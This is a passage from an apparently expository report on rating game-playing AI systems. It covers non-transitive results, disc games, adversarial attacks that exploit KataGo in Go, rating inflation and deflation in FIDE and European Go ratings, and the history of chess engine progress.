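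Besides transitivity, the Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply along a chain, so that rating gaps add up. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games that break this rule without containing any cycles. In one of them, player 1 beats each of the others in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3. But if each pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 110 in total and player 2 wins 140. Elo's rule fits ratings to total scores, so it rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 1 will win 39% of the games between them instead of 55%.

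Player 1 could be a program that plays perfectly but crashes in 45% of its games. Tang and colleagues' five-player example gave the wrong order because of an uneven schedule, but here the order is wrong even though every pair plays equally often.

### Separating the transitive part from the cyclic part

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split any complete set of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. The method starts from the log odds of each pairing, log(p_ij / p_ji), where p_ij is the chance that player i beats player j. Multiplied by 400 (with base-10 logarithms), this is the rating gap A_ij that would explain the pairing on its own. A player's rating r_i is the average of these gaps over all the players, counting zero for the player's gap with itself. Whatever the ratings leave unexplained is the cyclic part C_ij:

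A_ij = (r_i − r_j) + C_ij

In the example with two styles, the averages are +31 for the program, −80 for attackers and +49 for defenders.

| Pairing | Gap implied by the results | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program over attackers | 240.8 | 111.5 | 129.3 |
| Attackers over defenders | 0 | −129.3 | 129.3 |
| Defenders over program | 147.2 | 17.9 | 129.3 |

With three players, the cyclic part of each pairing around the loop is a third of the sum of the three gaps. Ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if this sum is zero for every set of three players. The name "cyclic part" is slightly misleading, because the sum can differ from zero when there is no cycle. For the three players with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, the cyclic part is about 170 points.

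One might try to fix the problem by giving each player several skills and adding them up with weights. But a weighted sum is a single number again, so the result is an ordinary rating. Balduzzi and colleagues instead combine each player's extra numbers with the opponent's. Their multidimensional Elo, which Tang and colleagues tested as Elo2k, has this form in its simplest version:

p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j)

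Here σ is the logistic function, r is now on the natural-log scale, and a and b are the extra numbers. Swapping the two players reverses the sign of the whole expression, as it should.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" tests its rating method on eight Go programs, seven variants of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Zen forms a cycle with two of the variants, one that relied on a value network, which evaluates positions, and one that relied on a policy network, which suggests moves.

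| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The multidimensional version fits better, but this is a weak test because it uses 24 numbers, three for each of eight programs, to describe 28 pairings.

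### The disc game

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and give each player only two numbers, u and v. In what they call a disc game, the chance that i beats j is

p_ij = σ(u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

If every v is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with u as the rating. If three players are spaced evenly around the unit circle, with u and v as their coordinates, the expression in brackets is the sine of 120 degrees, or 0.87, and each player beats the next 70% of the time. Apart from borderline cases, a disc game is fully cyclic if the smallest convex shape enclosing all the players' points contains the origin, and fully transitive if it doesn't. Any complete set of results can be written as a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues call this the disc decomposition.

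In a transitive disc game, one can choose the numbers so that every v is positive. Writing s_i for u_i / v_i, the formula becomes

p_ij = σ(v_i v_j (s_i − s_j))

Now s is the player's strength and v is the player's consistency. Very consistent players nearly always beat weaker opponents and nearly always lose to stronger ones, while inconsistent players score closer to 50% against everyone. The formula exactly reproduces the example that Elo ranked wrongly if the three players have strengths of 1.47, 0.98 and 0 and consistencies of 0.136, 3 and 1. The program that crashes in 45% of its games is rated the strongest player and by far the least consistent, which seems a fair description.

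Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that both multidimensional Elo and the disc decomposition can put players in the wrong order in a transitive game. Their fix compresses all winning margins towards the same size before fitting Elo ratings, then reverses the compression. If the compression is strong enough, a 55% win rate counts almost as much as a 95% one, so the players end up in the right order. This only works if the tester knows who usually wins each pairing, and testers rarely know that for human players.

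### When the schedule decides the rating

In the two-style example, a rating changed with the mix of opponents. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that this happens whenever rating gaps don't add up perfectly. Any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one stable set of ratings, meaning that Elo's updates don't change it on average. But when the gaps don't add up, some other schedule leads to a different stable set, even after unlimited games.

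The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players, so the rating difference between them must equal the sum of the gaps along the chain. If the program plays only attackers, and attackers play defenders, the program is rated 241 points above the defenders, even though they beat it 70% of the time. If it plays only defenders, it is rated 147 points below both groups. Mixed schedules give ratings in between.

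Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan also propose a measure of intransitivity. They add 1 to the size of the cyclic part and 1 to the size of the transitive part, then divide the first sum by the second. The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, in natural log odds. A value below 1 means the results are mainly transitive. The example with two styles has a value of 1.18, and the example with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95% has a value of 0.77.

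In simulated games of rock-paper-scissors, the measure stayed below 1 when three players could choose only rock or scissors, in different proportions. For instance, if they choose rock 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, the first beats the second 62.5% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. The first beats the third 75% of the time, close to the 73.5% predicted by adding the two rating gaps, and the measure is 0.37. When each player instead preferred a different one of the three options, the measure rose above 1 and kept rising as their preferences grew stronger. It took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, but gave a rough indication much sooner. Since it also needs results for every pair, it suits tests between programs better than tests with people.

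Adding copies of a player is one way to change the schedule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts that A will beat C only 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%. With unlimited copies, it would fall to 57%, because the games between A and C would no longer affect the fit.

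A laboratory can easily create this problem by rating a new program against a dozen earlier versions of itself, which probably share most of their habits. Human pools have the same problem if many players learned from the same coach or the same opening book. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest Nash averaging, which scores players against the mixture of opponents that is hardest to beat. Adding copies of an opponent doesn't change the scores, because the copies share its weight. Lanctot and colleagues object that this mixture can ignore most of the available tests and change sharply when someone adds or removes a player.

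### Cycles are widest in the middle

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are most common at middle skill levels. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of cycles at that skill level. Very bad players are alike because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and the best players are alike because strong opponents punish most weaknesses. At middle levels, there are many styles of roughly equal strength, each of which beats some of the others and loses to some.

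"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" examines nine games. For most of them, the researchers created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the depth of search and the random choices, and added some that tried to lose. They played these against one another, found the mixture of players that no opponent could beat on average, and put its members in the top group. They then repeated the process with the remaining players. A large group means that many players at that level counter one another. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends, including in Go on a 3×3 board and among AlphaStar's StarCraft II agents. The pattern did not hold for Blotto, an abstract game that theorists study but few people play.

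"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, the two strategies in a game first place stones in patterns that identify them to each other, and then one loses on purpose, according to a rule fixed in advance. No person would play like this, so the proof is little evidence about cycles among real players.

Human games fit the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analysed a billion games and found the most cycles around the most common ratings, and fewer among very strong and very weak players. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Chinese chess. With so few games, some of its cycles among players of similar strength are probably due to chance.

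This suggests that claims of "club level" play depend more on the testers' choice of opponents than claims of world-class play do. A very strong program may still have exploitable weaknesses.

### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see the network's weights.

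The first adversary took 0.13% as much computing to train as KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

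The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched version of KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary's results against the unpatched version depended on how many positions KataGo examined before each move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
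| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The adversary lets KataGo surround some of its stones with a large ring, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

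The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A win rate of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary 623 points above it, making the adversary by far the highest-rated Go player in the world. Its games against amateurs would put it below them, so no single rating can describe it.

The pattern also works for people. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the adversary's games and played without computer help on the Go server KGS. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that other people ran, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Others have used the pattern against several other leading programs, including Tencent's Fine Art.

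KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, so KataGo's ratings from ordinary games would have been accurate for years without revealing it.

### Defences that worked only against known attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was setting up the ring attack. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after the adversary trained further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

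In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks and also tried to build a more robust program. In each of nine training rounds, an adversary learned to beat the program, and the program then learned to beat that adversary.

| Defended program | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
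| KataGo, December 2023 | Gives up a group, then revives it | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The program that went through nine rounds reliably beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of games, using 26% as much computing as the program, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much. Almost all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences between them, but the defended programs treated them as new problems.

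The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the resources they required. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions instead of 512.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The team trained a Go program based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the website, estimates that this program is just short of superhuman when it examines 32,768 positions. The ring attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a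 program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

Repeated games against the same opponents are a more severe test for a program than for a person. A person who lost to the ring attack could learn to stop it from a short explanation, but a frozen program will keep losing to it in the same way.

### How circular are human results?

The usual reply is that cycles matter little in practice. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, a single rating usually predicted results best, although the Bradley–Terry model never held exactly. Bertrand and colleagues also found human play to be largely transitive. They fitted a single disc game to pairs who had met often in 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft games from professional and amateur tournaments. For chess, the fit was fully transitive once they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft looked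 less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

However, the chess evidence comes only from games between strong players, one rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, and the spinning-top picture predicts the fewest cycles in that range. People who have played each other 80 times may also not be typical. Tang and colleagues point out that transitivity is hard to test in most human data because most pairs of players have never played each other.

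Extra numbers per player help mainly when there are many games per player, which could explain why the studies also seem to disagree about whether they help. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairings in a set of game tables, and their method predicted the missing results better than Elo did, especially in cyclic games such as Blotto. Tang and colleagues reply that those tables list a win rate for each pairing, whereas real data consist of a few wins and losses for a small share of pairings.

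For AI systems, the bigger problem is that nearly all this evidence comes from games between people. Human players learn from one another and copy whatever beats them, so strong players rarely keep a glaring weakness for long. A program may have weaknesses unlike any person's, as the ring attack showed and as one team's ten wins against OpenAI Five suggest. Evidence that ratings predict games between people well is therefore only weak evidence that they will do so for games between people and a new program.

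### Testing for circular results

A tester can treat style like any other stratum. Coaches can often name the main styles in a game, and in StarCraft II the three races are an obvious division. A report can then give the program's rating against each style, along with the mix of styles that produced the overall rating. In the opening example, the report would give 2041 against attackers, 1653 against defenders, and 1835 for an equal mixture.

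If nobody knows which styles matter, the tester can have the program play several games against each opponent and look at the residuals, the actual scores minus the expected scores. Suppose the program plays ten games against each of 20 people rated 1800, half of them attackers. Its overall score of 55% predicts 5.5 points against each person, give or take about 1.6, but the actual scores cluster around 8 and 3. The earlier test of fit, with opponents in place of strata, would give a sum of about 65, when chance alone would exceed 30 only one time in 20. One game against each of 200 people would give the same rating, but a single win or loss per person would not reveal the problem.

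*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some of this information for a program that plays an online strategy game. The paper recalculates the ratings of 14,616 players from 173,776 ranked games, using two rating systems and several settings. The program comes first every time, with more than 95% confidence in five of six cases. The paper also gives the program's record against each of the two highest-rated humans. The program is significantly ahead of both, so its top rating doesn't come only from beating weaker players. But these records cover only opponents who happened to be on the ladder, and an adversary trained to beat the program might do much better.

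To find out how exploitable a program is, a tester can freeze it and train an opponent against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods, and estimated how exploitable each agent was from the trained opponent's success rate. An agent that had trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all those that had trained against opponents. Testers who can't train an opponent can pay strong players to look for weaknesses and give them unlimited attempts.

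Such a search can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The tester should therefore report how hard they looked, including how much computing power they used, how many games were played, and whether the attacker could query the program. After a patch, the tester needs to train new attackers, since every defended Go program did well against the old ones.

In a few games, testers can check for mistakes directly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can compute the best move in any position. It distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every position. A program can have a very high win rate without playing perfectly.

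For other games, a claim can include two figures, one for strength against a stated mix of ordinary opponents and one for strength against the most effective known attack. For KataGo in 2022, the first figure was far above that of any human professional. For the second, Pelrine used the ring attack in games on KGS and won more than 90% of them, which means that KataGo performed at least 380 points below him.

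## When the scale itself drifts

A frozen program will play as well in ten years as it does today, but its current rating may by then represent a different level of skill. Ratings inflate when a given rating comes to represent less skill, and deflate when it comes to represent more. Either can happen even if each game only transfers points between players, because players bring points into the pool when they join and take points out when they leave.

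Suppose that every year 100 newcomers join a pool of 1,000 players, each starting with a rating of 1500, and 100 other players quit. The newcomers bring in 150,000 points. If the players who quit have an average rating of 1400, they take out 140,000 points, and the pool's average rating rises by 10. If they average 1700, they take out 170,000, and the pool's average falls by 20.

The second case is more typical of a game like chess, where people join as weak players and take points from others as they improve. If each generation learns as well as the last, the skill in the pool stays the same while the ratings fall, which is deflation.

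With a fixed starting rating, this drift eventually stops. As the pool's ratings fall, people quit with lower ratings, so each year's loss is smaller than the last. If players always improve by 200 points over a career, the pool will be about 130 points lower after ten years and will settle at 200 points lower, when people quit with the same 1500 they started with. But FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating from results against players already on the list, so newcomers join on the lowered scale and nothing raises it again.

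### Other sources of drift

In practice, the winner doesn't always gain as many points as the loser loses. If a junior with a K-factor of 40 beats an equally rated adult with a K-factor of 20, the junior gains 20 points and the adult loses 10, so the game adds 10 points to the system. If the adult wins, the game removes 10. Because juniors tend to improve, the difference in K usually adds points overall and offsets some of the deflation. But two juniors with the same K only trade points with each other, however much both have improved. Chess Scotland's system therefore gives points to both players when equally rated juniors draw.

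Rating floors also distort the scale. In 2020 the European Go Federation recorded anyone weaker than 20 kyu, a beginner's grade, as exactly 20 kyu, so people who beat these players gained too many rating points. According to the European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020), one argument for lowering the floor was that the existing one distorted ratings up to about 17 kyu.

Inactive players keep ratings that no longer match their skill. During the pandemic, many young players improved online while their official ratings stayed the same. The Indian player Velpula Sarayu was rated 1845 when she beat several strong players in July 2023. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who monitors tournaments for cheating, estimated her strength at 2398, while a second formula, fitted to teenage women, gave 2224. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan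 calculates that each of her master-level opponents ended up about 5 rating points lower than if her rating had been fair.

A season reset on a video game ladder can change the scale overnight. If the reset moves everyone halfway towards 1500, a player rated 2100 drops to 1800, and a program that earned an 1800 rating the week before looks equal to someone who would usually beat it.

A strong AI account takes points from other players in the same way as an improving player. If it joins at 1500 and climbs to 3000, it takes 1,500 points from the people it beats, an average of 1.5 points per player in a pool of 1,000. Twenty such accounts would take an average of 30 points per player, mostly from the strongest players, since the matchmaker would pair the accounts with them. People who cheat with engines have a similar effect, and when a site closes their accounts, the points leave the pool unless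 the site refunds them.

In the online Ludo data of Maitra and colleagues, every player started at 1000, but after two and a half months the average rating was 1096 and more than three-quarters of players were above 1000. The average could not have risen if it included every player and winners gained exactly as many points as losers lost. The K-factor fell from 60 to 16 as players gained experience, so a game between a new player and an experienced one could create points, though I don't know whether that explains the whole rise. A program that had just joined at 1000 would have looked average, but only between 10% and 25% of players had lower ratings.

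To prevent inflation, Codeforces' published formula subtracts up to 10 points from everyone in a round if the strongest contestants would otherwise gain points as a group. But contestants who secretly use AI models can also distort problem ratings. In the earlier example, 40 of 161 contestants solved a problem, which gave it a difficulty of 2000. If 20 of the contestants rated 1600 had used a model that solved it, about 58 people would have solved it, and its difficulty would have been about 1860. An AI system tested on such problems would be rated too low. This might partly explain why models' ratings fell on recent contests in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

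### FIDE's correction of 2024

In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), a report to FIDE, Sonas showed that favourites were scoring less than predicted and argued that FIDE ratings had become too spread out. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated 1000 should have scored 8% but scored 19%, the score expected of someone rated 1144. Players rated 2200 performed like players rated 1865. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating.

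Sonas mainly blamed the starting ratings. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, so their starting ratings were probably too low. Newcomers who started above 2000 lost points, so theirs were probably too high. The two errors roughly cancelled out. But by 2015 far more people were joining with very low ratings, and they took points from established players, who then took points from their own opponents.

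There was some evidence that the deflation had reached the top of the list. The number of players rated 2200 or more stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, while the rest of the list grew enormously. However, such a plateau could also occur without deflation. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth had fitted a population-growth curve to the number of players rated 2203 or more, and the curve levelled off at about 22,250 without any change in the scale. The recent fall in the number of masters is better evidence, since that curve only rises.

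FIDE's correction took effect on 1 March 2024. Every player rated below 2000 received

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

extra points. Someone rated 1000 moved to 1400, someone rated 1500 to 1700, and someone rated 1900 to 1940. About 350,000 players gained points and close to 70,000 kept their ratings, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. Nobody overtook anybody else. FIDE said it had begun the review after professional players and officials complained of deflation caused by earlier rule changes.

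FIDE also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400. In Sonas's simulations, the deflation quickly returned if FIDE still allowed ratings below 1400. A newcomer's first rating is now calculated with two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which work like the prior in BayesElo. A newcomer who scores 1 out of 5 against players rated 1500 would get a first rating of about 1260 without the imaginary games and 1430 with them.

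The same simulations suggested that the compression would remove only about two-thirds of the gap between favourites' predicted and actual scores, because it left ratings above 2000 unchanged. *CSE702 Week 2+*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes, assessed the new scale by the quality of players' moves and found it in good order by the end of January 2025. But some players were making more errors than a rating of 1400 implies, and the notes recommend letting ratings fall to 1200 or lower. In June 2025, *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) pointed to a pile-up of players at 1400 and argued that ratings above 2000 were still deflating. Its charts also show a growing number of players around 1500, but that could simply mean that more beginners were joining, which lowers the average rating even if the scale is stable.

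### Rules that apply to some players only

FIDE's 400-point rule treats any larger rating gap as 400 points, so a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. A grandmaster with a K of 10 could therefore gain 0.8 rating points by beating any amateur. On 1 October 2025 FIDE stopped applying the rule to players rated 2650 or more, about 70 people. In Friedel's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (2025), Sonas reports that players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 out of 199 against opponents rated below 2000. A player scoring at that rate would get about 12.5 out of 13, and would now lose about 5 rating points if rated 2650 or more but gain about 5 if rated just below that.

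The new rule also removes points from the pool, because FIDE's wording still applies the 400-point cap to the weaker player. If a 1900-rated player with a K of 20 loses to a 2650-rated grandmaster, the amateur loses 1.6 points and the grandmaster gains none. Sonas counted only about 13 games a month between players at roughly these levels, so the effect on the whole scale must be tiny. Since December 2024, FIDE has not rated rapid and blitz games if the gap is 600 points or more and one player is rated above 2600, according to its *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024).

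The conditions behind standard ratings are changing too. In January 2026, FIDE began allowing approved major events to use only 45 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move and still count towards these ratings. In October, ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reported that FIDE planned to allow 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move without special approval. People generally play worse with less time, so a standard rating from 2027 may reflect slightly weaker play than the same rating from 2025.

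### A similar problem in Go

The European Go Federation's commission found some evidence that a player of 2 dan strength in 2000 would have been rated 1 dan in 2020 without getting any worse. One grade is worth 100 points on the federation's scale, so the drift averaged about 5 points a year. The drift occurred even though the system already gave winners slightly more points than it took from losers, to allow for players improving.

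The commission proposed a larger bonus after every game, about 3 points for someone rated 1000 and less than 1 for someone rated 2150. It also proposed changes to the K-factor and to the formula for expected scores. The harder question was when the changes should start. If the federation applied them only to new games, nobody's grade would change, but the correction would take years to have much effect. If it recalculated ratings since 2000, they would be more accurate, but players would move by up to a grade, with the commission's convenor, for example, going from 2064 to 2150. The commission called this a political decision and left it to the federation, which introduced its update in April 2021.

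### Rating players by their moves

Game results can't show whether a 2700 player in 1990 was as good as a 2700 player in 2010, because players in 1990 never played against players in 2010. Regan's method avoids this problem by using a chess engine to evaluate each player's moves.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. For each move they calculated δ, how much worse it was than the best move, counting differences for less when one side was already well ahead. Their model assigns the move a weight

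y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and a probability of p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. The two skill parameters are s, the player's sensitivity to small differences, and c, which governs how reliably the player avoids bad moves. Suppose a position is equal and has only two legal moves, one of which loses a pawn. With the parameters that Regan, Macieja and Haworth report for 2006 to 2009, a player rated 2700 would choose the bad move about 11% of the time, and a player rated 1600 about 21%.

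To turn the parameters into a rating, they calculated the average error per move that a player with those parameters would make in a fixed set of positions. They then fitted a straight line relating this error to the ratings of players from 2006 to 2009, and used it to estimate ratings for earlier players with the same official ratings.

| Official rating | Estimate from moves, 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
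| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2700 | too few games | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, the earlier players would have made better moves than later players with the same rating. The earlier players were about 10 to 20 points better at 2500 and 2600, but 30 to 55 points worse at the other levels. Regan and colleagues conclude that there was no overall inflation, and the differences are small compared with the method's precision. A 2700 of the early 1990s was probably about equal to a 2700 of the late 2000s, or slightly weaker.

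They distinguish this from another common meaning of inflation, in which a rating loses value because more people reach it. Anatoly Karpov topped the list in 1981 with 2695, and thirty years later 45 players had ratings of 2700 or more. That was inflation in this second sense, but their analysis suggests that the 45 players had earned their ratings by playing at least as well as Karpov had.

More recent evidence points to deflation. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* found that the average error per move fell at every rating level between 2000 and 2019, so a player in 2019 was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000. Regan's 2023 post tested Sonas's proposal by measuring how often players chose one of an engine's three best moves without making a serious error. Regan extended the trend among players rated above 2000 to lower ratings and estimated that someone rated 1000 should have been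 rated about 1335, whereas Sonas had estimated 1400 from game results alone.

### When people improve

Ratings don't reflect an improvement that everyone in the pool shares. If every chess player became 100 points stronger overnight, expected scores and ratings would stay the same. This is deflation by the definition used here, because each rating would stand for more skill, even though nothing would have gone wrong with the rating system.

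Go professionals seem to have improved in roughly this way after AlphaGo. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. They found that people made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and were more often good ones. Some of the improvement presumably came from memorising the programs' openings, but playing memorised good moves still makes a person a stronger opponent for a program.

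Computer analysis probably improved chess players too, but over decades, so its effect is harder to separate from other changes such as better coaching and more players. The historical estimates show how much standards can rise. Sonas's ratings, based on results against contemporaries, put the nineteenth-century champions Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz well above 2700, but Regan and colleagues estimate Morphy's rating at 2344 from his 59 most important games.

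### How claims about AI age

Suppose a frozen program is rated 1800, ahead of 90% of the players on a list, and the best human is rated 2800. Ten years later, researchers test the program again.

| What happened to the human players | Program's new rating | Its percentile | Points behind the best human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ratings fell by 100, skill unchanged | 1700 | 90th | 1,000 |
| Everyone improved by 100 points, ratings unchanged | 1700 | about 80th | 1,100 |
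| Only the champion improved, by 100 points | 1800 | 90th | 1,100 |
| Many beginners joined the list | 1800 | above 90th | 1,000 |

The 80th percentile figure is based on the assumption that ratings follow a normal curve centred on 1500. In the first two rows, the new rating is the same, and only the percentile and the gap to the champion show whether people got better. In the last row, the program's percentile rises although neither the program nor any existing player has changed.

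FIDE's compression was a change of the first kind, except that it raised ratings and changed the gaps between them. A program rated 1500 on FIDE's scale in February 2024 was equivalent to one rated 1700 a month later. Comparing the old number with the new list would place the program near the bottom. Before the change, a program rated 1600 seemed to have an expected score of 91% against one rated 1200. Their converted ratings, 1760 and 1520, give 80%.

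A "best human" threshold depends on one person's recent results. Carlsen was rated 2853 in July 2015 and 2839 in September 2025, so a program rated 2845 would have been below the best human on the first date and above him on the second. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports that Carlsen lost a significant number of points at a tournament before the July 2026 list but stayed first. A threshold based on the average of the top ten would move less.

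### Keeping ratings comparable over time

The simplest remedy is a frozen anchor, a program whose version, hardware and time limit never change. If it scores 50% against people rated 1800 in one decade and against people rated 1750 in the next, a rating of 1750 now represents the same skill that 1800 did. With no draws, about 400 games at each date would be just enough to detect a shift of 50 points, a change that took about ten years in European Go. But we can't tell from the anchor whether the scale drifted or people improved. People can also learn to beat that particular program, as they did with KataGo, and its rating would then fall even if they played no better against other opponents.

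Developers can also keep old versions of a system and have new ones play them. If a version tested against people in 2020 was rated 2100, and the 2026 version scores 76% against it, the new version is rated 2300 on the 2020 scale. This measures progress without new human games. However, the versions may share weaknesses that only people exploit, and the link to people still dates from 2020. Having the old version play today's people as well would update the link, but it would require new human games.

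A claim can instead name a dated group of people, such as "ahead of 90% of the active players on FIDE's July 2025 list". Such a claim stays true if it was true at the time, but it becomes less useful as the people change. Repeating the test means recruiting a new sample, and a difference in who volunteers could look like a change in skill.

Ratings based on move quality don't depend on the current pool of players, and researchers can apply them to old games. Regan has proposed using them to reset the whole FIDE scale. One reader of the 2023 post objected that human ratings should use only human results, since computer chess is practically a different game. Regan replied that the measures are calibrated to human play and that, after the reset, ratings would still change only through game results.

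That calibration is also a weakness, because Regan's newer model learned from games played between 2010 and 2019, and any distortion in the ratings of those years is part of its scale. The estimates can also be noisy. Kasparov's was 2813 at the Linares tournament in 1993 and 2481 a year later. They also don't fully account for how hard a player's positions were, or reflect the player's skill in setting the opponent difficult problems.

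For AI systems, the main limit is the strength of the engine that judges the moves. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan's current analysis is reliable up to a rating of about 3100, so it can't distinguish among the best programs. It may also misjudge a language model that usually plays good moves but then makes a blunder no person would, since its error model was fitted to human players.

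A later engine could do better if the moves still exist. Regan and Haworth had trouble finding games by players rated below 2000 because few tournaments had kept them. Researchers who test an AI system against people can avoid this problem by publishing every game in full, with the date and each player's rating on that day.

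## From rating curves to capability forecasts

If a rating scale stays comparable over the years, researchers can plot the strength of the best programs against time and extend the line to a human level. Chess has the longest record of this kind, so it is the best test of such forecasts.

### Forty-nine years in chess

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. The count starts in 1957 with Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game, which was rated about 800. It ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose members played commercial engines against one another on ordinary computers. The highest human rating by then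 was Kasparov's 2851.

The evidence for the starting point is weak. The figure of 800 comes from a chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which names no source, and another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Beginner level is also only one possible starting point. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives the program Mac Hack a rating of about 1500, typical of a club player, in the mid-1960s. The later dates in this table come from Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, and from *Chess and Informatics*, a set of slides.

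| Level | Early program at that level | Years before the 2006 crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner (800) | Bernstein's program, 1957 | 49 |
| Club player (1500) | Mac Hack, mid-1960s | about 40 |
| Master (2200) | Cray Blitz, 1981 | 25 |
| International master (2400) | HiTech, 1988 | 18 |
| Grandmaster (2500) | Deep Thought, about 1988 | about 18 |

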